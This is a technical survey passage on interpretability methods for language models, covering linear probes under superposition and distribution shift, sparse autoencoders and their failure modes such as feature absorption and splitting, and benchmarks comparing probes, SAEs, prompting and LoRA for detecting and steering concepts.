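Interference between overlapping features makes probes less accurate. Suppose a concept has the value 0 or 1 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and the probe uses the concept's own direction with a threshold of 0.5. Errors are extremely rare when 20 other features are active in random directions, but the probe is wrong about 16% of the time when 1,000 are.

A trained probe can reduce this interference by tilting away from the other features. Garg and colleagues show that the probe can be almost perpendicular to the direction the model writes without losing accuracy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore distinguishes a filter, the best direction for reading a concept, from a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe finds a filter, and one can estimate the pattern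 by subtracting the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes based on this difference of averages classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, but found directions that influenced the model's output more. In the work on conflicting instructions, both methods separated the two classes cleanly, but their directions were nearly unrelated, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.069.

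Superposition can also make a probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In one example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and exactly two are active at a time, each with the value 1. The training data contain the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The probe for feature 1 that separates these pairs by the widest margin points 30 degrees away from feature 1's direction and gives readouts of 0.87 and −0.87. Its readout for the new pair {1, 3} is exactly 0, which doesn't show whether feature 1 is active. A probe along feature 1's own direction would classify all three pairs correctly, but the training data give no reason to choose it.

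In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) withheld combinations in this way in larger synthetic data with known features. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations. A nonlinear method that searched for a few active features separately for each input reached 92%, and 97% when given the true directions. They estimate, leaving out constants, that a million concepts with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear probes. A layer with 4,096 dimensions would fall between these estimates. They could not test new combinations on real text because no public benchmark withholds them, so it is unknown how often probes on language models fail for this reason.

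### When the data change

Several recent studies trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the truth of medical statements performed well across changes in style and specialty, but lost 0.12 to 0.21 AUROC on new collections of questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct had little in common across tasks and did not transfer. According to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), a new probe trained on each dataset can still predict correctness, so the activations still contain the information, but their relation to correctness changes.

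A probe can transfer better to a new version of a model than to new text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on a base model, ranked requests about as well on two successors, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they seem to respond partly to alarming words.

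The relation can even change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After this, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. One explanation is that the probe had detected which answer the model was expected to give. That answer is normally the true one, so the two are confounded, like sentiment and topic, until the opposite-day prompt separates them.

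The researchers therefore trained a new probe to classify examples from both situations correctly. It remained reliable for general science questions during long conversations. But after the model had argued that it was conscious, or had talked about the spiritual power of chakras, the probe's readouts for questions on those topics reversed. When the model played both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the readouts switched back and forth as it changed roles. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

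Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which need not mean that its underlying knowledge changes. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish whether the direction they probed affects the model's answers. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with long inputs and multi-turn exchanges.

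## Sparse autoencoders as a way to separate superposed features

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled concepts. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The weights form a code that is usually much longer than the activation vector and almost entirely zeros. The aim is coordinate disentanglement in this code, so that each feature has its own coordinate even if the layer's coordinates each mix several features.

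### Encoder, decoder and loss

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried sparse autoencoders on a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest transformer that has one. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of each feature *i*:

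fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions dᵢ, which have length 1:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation and pushes most activations to zero. Fixing the length of dᵢ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

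The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the detailed analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues also tried more powerful methods for finding sparse descriptions, but chose the SAE partly because it scales to more data and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder has about the same power as an MLP layer, which makes this less of a concern.

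"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) describes an earlier attempt to build models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, in which the neurons remained polysemantic. It explains this result with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts perfectly for A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features.

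### Why sparsity can pick out the axes

Independence alone was not enough to identify the factors behind images, because a round Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation. Sparse features do not have a round distribution. If two features have perpendicular directions and each is independently active on 5% of tokens, with a value between 0 and 1, then about 90% of the activation vectors are zero, 9.5% lie along one of the two feature directions, and only 0.25% lie between them.

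A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees represents these data less sparsely. The original dictionary represents the vector (1, 0) with one feature at activation 1. The rotated one needs 0.71 of (1, 1)/√2 plus 0.71 of (1, −1)/√2, so two features are active and the penalty rises from 1 to 1.41. Activations can't be negative, so the rotated dictionary also needs a third direction to represent (0, 1). Averaged over all tokens, its penalty is about 39% higher.

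This advantage depends on the two features rarely being active together. When both have the value 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 with the original dictionary but 1.41 with the rotated one, which represents both with a single feature. An SAE with spare capacity can therefore lower its loss by adding a direction for a frequent combination of features, and this leads to several of the failures described below.

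When there are more features than dimensions, many different sums of dictionary directions give the same activation vector, and the sparsity penalty also selects among them by favoring the sum with the lowest penalty. That sum is usually the right one if few features are active. In the pentagon, however, features 1 and 3 together give the same vector as a weaker feature 2, so the penalty selects feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 were the active ones.

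### Linear recovery, sparse coding, measurement

The argument of Klindt and colleagues that a sparse method can recover the features of a superposed layer has three steps.

1. **Linear recovery.** If a network trained to classify its inputs reaches the lowest possible loss, and the data arise in a certain way, its representation is a linear function of the true factors. The nonlinear problem that defeated unsupervised learning on images then reduces to undoing a matrix.
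2. **Sparse coding.** Compressed sensing then makes it possible to recover the individual features if few enough are active at once. Classical sparse coding alternates between finding the best code for every vector and improving the dictionary. An SAE replaces the slow search for codes with one pass through its encoder.
3. **Measurement.** Nobody has the list of true features, so researchers can't compute a score such as MCC. Klindt and colleagues use interpretability in its place, on the assumption that a unit for elephants is easier to interpret than one for elephants and balls. Reordering the features doesn't change their average interpretability, while mixing them lowers it.

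The word intrusion task measures interpretability by asking people to find the odd one out in a set such as "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on word vectors in which precision on this kind of task rose from 46% with a dense code to 92% with a sparse one.

The case for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate superposed features has three weaknesses. First, the theorem behind linear recovery assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are factors, but under superposition it has fewer. The theorem also assumes that the factors lie on a sphere, whereas SAEs assume that they are mostly zero. Second, an SAE's encoder is too simple to recover the factors as well as possible, even where the theory says recovery is possible. Third, judgements of interpretability depend on context. For example, the word that doesn't belong in "apple,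 orange, android" is "orange" if the topic is operating systems and "android" if the topic is fruit.

SAEs can be checked directly in toy networks, where the true features are known. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* describes pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights to compress the same 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With 16 and 32 neurons, the two networks in a pair looked much more alike when compared by their SAE features instead of their neurons. This was not true with 8 neurons, where the networks had fewer features in common. The SAE features also matched the true features better than the neurons did.

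### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features still in use |
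|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

For the one-layer model, the researchers had focused on features whose meaning they could check by counting tokens, such as features for Arabic script or DNA sequences. They compared how likely those tokens were when the feature was active with how likely they were in general. Abstract concepts have no such list of tokens, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a description of each feature matched text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge,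 although the SAE was trained only on text. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages.

Other researchers automate the whole procedure by having a language model write a description of a feature from examples and then use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published at about the same time as the one-layer study, also used automated scoring and found SAE features more interpretable than directions from other methods.

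The 0-to-3 rating covers only text on which the feature is active, so it measures precision but not recall. A feature that is inactive on a tenth of the cases it seems to represent can still get a perfect rating.

### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for those silent cases in hundreds of SAEs. They used the first letter of a word as the concept, since the correct answer is known. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models.

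SAEs split some concepts across several features. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe that used only one of these features detected the letter much less well than a probe that used both. Larger dictionaries split concepts further, for example from mathematics into algebra and geometry. The sparsity penalty causes this because a text about algebra would otherwise activate one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, and a single feature for their sum has a smaller penalty. Splitting does little harm as long as a researcher can find all the parts.

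Absorption also lowers the penalty, but is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for every token that starts with S contains a vector *s*, and the activation for "short" also contains a vector *h*, where *s* and *h* are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" is *s* + *h*. An SAE with one feature per concept activates both features at 1, giving a penalty of 2.

A solution with a lower sparsity penalty gives the "short" feature the direction (s + h)/√2, so this feature alone reconstructs the word with an activation of 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off for "short". It does so if its encoder takes the dot product with s − h, which gives 1 for an ordinary S-word and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect. It would fail only for a token that contained *h* without *s*, which never occurs because "short" always starts with S.

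Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy and reproduced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the SAE learned all four exactly. When one was active only if another was, the SAE merged them as described. Since the features already had separate directions, the failure came from the SAE.

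They found a real example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting this feature to zero reduced the score of the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the feature.

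Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on two other models. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, so the obvious ways of refining a dictionary make the problem worse. Their measure counts only cases where one feature takes over completely, so it probably underestimates the problem. No SAE matched a linear probe at detecting first letters.

### Concepts that lie on curves

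The representations of the weekdays lie on a circle, but an SAE can describe that circle only with straight directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how SAEs represent such curved, low-dimensional structures, which they loosely call manifolds. In the best case, which they call capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the curve, and the same group is active for every point on it. Alternatively, the features can tile the curve, with each one covering a stretch of it.

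With four directions evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two neighbours has a sparsity penalty of 1.41. With twelve directions, the penalty at such a point is only 1.04. A dictionary with spare features can therefore always lower its loss a little by tiling the circle with narrower pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that rebuilding each curve took far more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active every ten years, matching the last digit, and others that represented the decade. The researchers call this state dilution, because many partly redundant features overlap and none of them reveals the curve's shape. If the weekdays are seven separate positions, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, one feature per day describes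 them fairly well. Dilution is a more serious problem for years, temperatures or colours.

The features that tile one curve also need not point in similar directions. In this study, grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the circles, failed to recover the known groups. Grouping them by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

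### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Rotating every tile on the circle by ten degrees gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study this instability in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features. Near identifiability is necessary for recovering the true features but does not guarantee it, and researchers can test for it without knowing what the true features are.

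A stable dictionary is not enough. Nelson and colleagues proved that there are dictionaries for which any encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The pentagon's ambiguous vectors show how this can happen. To exclude it, they adapted a condition from compressed sensing. For a code z and a dictionary D,

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

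so the code and the vector it produces have nearly the same length. This means that the directions involved are nearly perpendicular. Checking every possible combination of features is infeasible, so they require the condition only for combinations that the data actually produce. If it holds, the reconstruction is accurate and the features occur in varied enough combinations, two runs must nearly agree.

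They started from a TopK SAE, a common design that keeps the *k* largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. They then made three changes, one after another:

- The SAE keeps the *k* activations that are largest in absolute value, so one direction can serve a feature and its opposite.
- A new penalty discourages overlap between features that are active together.
- The encoder refines its answer in five steps instead of one.

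The table shows agreement between runs with different seeds, first on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, then on activations of the language model Pythia-160M. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched directions.

| SAE | Synthetic: code overlap | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: reconstruction error |
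|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| Signed activations | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full method almost solves the problem. On Pythia, it gives the best reconstruction but the worst stability, and no variant improves both. Nelson and colleagues attribute the Pythia result to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the synthetic ones, are not sparse sums of fixed directions. If concepts lie on curves, several sets of features may tile them about equally well.

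### Comparison with probes and simple baselines

Interpretable features are useful for detecting or steering concepts only if they perform about as well as methods that need less compute. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. In the steering test, the researchers tried to make Gemma 2 models include the concept in their answers. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

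| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Most of the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) deficit in detection comes from its feature labels, since using training examples to pick the feature raises its score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader concepts. But a classifier that only counted words, and never saw the model's activations, did about as well as the SAE with the better-chosen feature. Picking the feature this way didn't improve steering, and the linear probe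 steered worse than the SAE despite being among the best detectors.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) avoids that problem by selecting SAE features from labelled data. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers trained five standard types of classifier on the activations, plus probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They then chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the SAE probes included and once without. An SAE probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were included.

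SAE probes were expected to help when data are poor, because a probe that uses a small set of meaningful features should be less likely to learn misleading patterns. On average, they gave no gain when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were flipped. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, partly because they used irrelevant features. In a task about whether a sentence mentions a living room, one of the eight chosen features responded to laboratory equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024.

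*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One disentanglement measure tests whether probes for other classes still work after the features most relevant to one class are set to zero. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual target in SAE research, did not reliably bring better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations, reconstructed slightly worse but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. Simple baselines still beat SAEs on several tasks.

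*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the most direct reply to AxBench, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post, compared this with the tags, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum. With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B through SAE features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums. It still scored lower than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

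AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Their result therefore shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well and that poor labels had hidden, but not that an SAE has a feature for every concept a user might name. They selected features partly by their effect on the model's output, but features selected only by when they are active steered about as well. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for testing whether a feature's label is right than for practical use.

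## Changing one concept without changing the others

The steering tests in AxBench measure whether a concept appears in a model's answers and whether the answers stay fluent, but not whether other concepts change too. Interventional disentanglement requires checking this, because an edit to one concept has to leave the others unchanged. Two experiments on language models, from 2024 and 2026, run this check on concepts with known labels.

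### Swapping a city's country

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the check on Llama 2 7B, using facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Their benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

The test replaces part of one activation vector with the same part of another. Researchers record the residual stream at the last token of "Paris" while the model reads a question about the city, and do the same for "Tokyo" in another sentence. They then overwrite the part of the Paris vector that should encode the country with the same part of the Tokyo vector, and let the model finish processing the question. If that part encodes only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

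In the rotated code for sentiment and tense, we can give "loved" the sentiment of "hates" by changing its value along the sentiment direction from 1 to −1. This yields the vector for "hated" without changing the tense.

Huang and colleagues computed two scores and averaged them into an overall score. The cause score is how often the model's answer about the target attribute changes to the second entity's value. The isolation score is how often its answers about the other attributes stay correct for the first entity.

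The methods differ in how they choose the part to swap. Principal component analysis (PCA) and an SAE learn directions without labels, and a classifier then picks the ones that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects neurons, and distributed alignment search (DAS) selects a subspace. Both train on the swaps, adjusting the selection so that a swap produces the second entity's value. The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train to keep the other attributes unchanged. The table gives percentages for entities that were not in the training data.

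| Method | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Overall score, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| Swapping the whole vector | not reported | not reported | 40.5 |
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| DBM | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| MDBM | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because an edit that did nothing would score about 48. Its cause score would be near 0, and its isolation score would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, about 95%. The SAE's overall score is barely above 48. For a city's language, it gets 91.8 on isolation but only 5.0 on cause, which is close to no edit at all.

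DAS changes the country more often than the other methods do, but most of the time it also changes other attributes. MDAS, which trains on the other attributes as well, raises isolation from 30.1 to 82.7 but lowers cause by 18 points. It could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and all five methods that trained on labels or swaps failed on the same pairs. It is debatable whether this is a failure for country and language. If Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese, so a model that infers the language from the country would be right to change both, though RAVEL counts the change in language as an error.

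These results date from early 2024. The SAE had 16,384 features, while the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet later that year had millions, so its ranking is weak evidence about later SAEs. The experiment also edited only one token position in one model.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

RAVEL's attributes depend on one another, which makes side effects hard to judge. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), Mueller and colleagues chose concepts that can vary independently and generated their own text.

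They wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence step by step and chooses among alternatives at random. Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

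Generating the text also let them control how the concepts correlate. They oversampled sentences that were both scientific and positive, raising the correlation in the training data from 0 to 1, but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences. A method that learns "science" and "positive" as a single concept will therefore do worse on the test.

The two models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained eleven linear probes, one for each concept value, and four kinds of SAE. The ReLU and TopK SAEs are standard designs. SpADE activates a feature according to how close the activation vector is to it, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. The researchers trained the probes and the first three SAEs on each model's middle layer but the SSAE on the last layer, so its results are not exactly comparable with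 the others. They also tested published SAEs trained on ordinary text.

### What the correlations predicted

The first tests measured how well each method read the concepts, without any edits. They used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each concept with its best single feature. Probes scored highest until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9, where their scores dropped sharply. The SSAE scored lower but stayed level up to a correlation of 1. Among the SAEs, the SSAE and TopK did best. The published SAEs did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences, so a researcher with a large general SAE may not need special data for each concept.

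Every SAE design got high DCI scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but a low one for completeness. This means that most features helped predict only one concept and a simple classifier could recover every concept, but each concept was spread over many features. To count the features per concept, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Probe performance levelled off at about ten features for most designs, but was still rising at fifty for the ReLU design.

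A high disentanglement score can be misleading here, because an SAE has thousands of features and there were only four concepts. Joshi and colleagues showed that the score rises with the length of the code even when every coordinate still mixes concepts. The models' original neurons scored worse than the SAEs, but part of that difference may come from code length.

Taken at face value, the scores imply that steering with a feature that carries one concept should change only that concept. If steering fails, the effect should be too weak, since a single feature holds only part of the concept.

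### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

To test the prediction, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the edit could change the model's behaviour. Then they measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed, using probes on the model's last layer as a stand-in for its output.

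Steering worked in the sense that AxBench measures, since each feature raised its own concept. But it also moved many of the others. Two scores summarise by how much. Selectivity describes a feature:

selectivity = |change in its own concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

Independence is a score for a concept. It is the change that the concept's own feature causes in it, divided by the sum of the changes that other concepts' features cause in it. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific has to make it less of a news report.

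Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and shifts each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5. The selectivity is 2/3.5, or 0.57. A score of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect, and the score has no upper limit. The table gives the average for each SAE, with the best single feature or concept in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
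|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

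Every average is below 1. A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 moves the other concepts, in total, 3.4 times as much as its own. Some individual concepts scored much higher than the average, so selective control is possible for some concepts. Adding a concept to the list can only increase the sum in the denominator, so scores from different sets of concepts are not comparable.

Correlations in the training data do not explain the side effects. For Gemma's TopK SAE, selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1, and the pattern of side effects looked much the same at both.

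The measuring probes could be at fault. On ordinary sentences, they predicted their own concept almost perfectly and the others no better than chance, which rules out crude confusion between the concepts. But this does not fully establish that the probes are reliable on activations pushed five times beyond their usual maximum, since their training data included no such activations.

### Why the effects add up and still spill over

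One explanation for the side effects would be that features interact inside the network, so that the effect of one depends on the state of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once. They call two features disjoint if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

They steered pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation and compared the predicted change with the actual one. For science and for positive sentiment, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in both models and all three SAE designs in the table, so the features hardly interacted.

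The effects of steering two features can add up even when each feature also changes the other's concept. In an invented example, steering a science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and those of the past tense by 0.6, while steering a past-tense feature raises the log-odds of the past tense by 2 and lowers those of science by 0.4. Steering both raises the log-odds of science by 1.6 and those of the past tense by 2.6, which are the sums of the separate effects.

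For these pushes, the layers after the edit behave almost like a fixed matrix. The effects of pushes add under any fixed matrix, but selectivity also requires the off-diagonal entries to be close to zero. Researchers therefore can't show that two mechanisms are independent by showing that they occupy separate parts of the network or don't interact. They have to change one and look at the output.

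Additivity may make it possible to change one concept without changing another. In the example, steering the science feature at full strength and the past-tense feature at −0.3 times its full strength would raise science by 2.12 and leave the tense unchanged. This assumes that the effects also scale in proportion to strength and reverse at negative strengths, but the experiment tested only positive strengths.

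The later layers may link the concepts because they are correlated in ordinary text. Scientific prose uses the passive more than fiction does, and a model trained on ordinary text will have learned this. Strengthening the science feature in such a model should make a passive sentence more likely, even if the feature represents only science. The grammar made the four concepts unrelated in the SAEs' training data, but it did not change what the language models had already learned. Mueller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

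Their experiment was narrow. Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are much smaller than current models, the four concepts are all categorical, and the sentences come from a grammar with a modest vocabulary. They steered each concept through a single feature, although each concept was spread over about ten. They aim to find out why steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often. One of these, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), covers 500 concepts and measures what steering does to fluency, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety. These tests measure general damage, so they would not show whether steering a feature for science also changes the tense.

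### Features that detect and features that control

MCC and DCI compare activations with labels, so they test only a feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. Steering adds the decoder direction, and these metrics don't measure how the rest of the network responds to it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for features of Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix (the logit lens) and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model processed a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the best-ranked listed token rose, with a small correction for its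 rank. An output score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes one of its listed tokens almost certain to come next.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. Features in the layers in between mostly scored low on both.

A feature in layer 8 of the 2-billion-parameter model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength barely changed the text. At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

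Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with these results on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
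| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the gain as twofold to threefold, which is true relative to the published figures, but relative to their own repetition it is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filter also appears to drop a concept from the average whenever it removes that concept's feature, whereas the LoRA score covers all concepts. The result is good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer well, and weaker evidence that SAEs have caught up with LoRA.

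The side effects in the four-concept experiment could also have come from a poor choice of features. Mueller and colleagues had selected features by correlation, which favours those that detect a concept over those that control the output. They repeated the experiment with the features that had the largest estimated effect on the final probes. This made steering stronger but slightly less selective.

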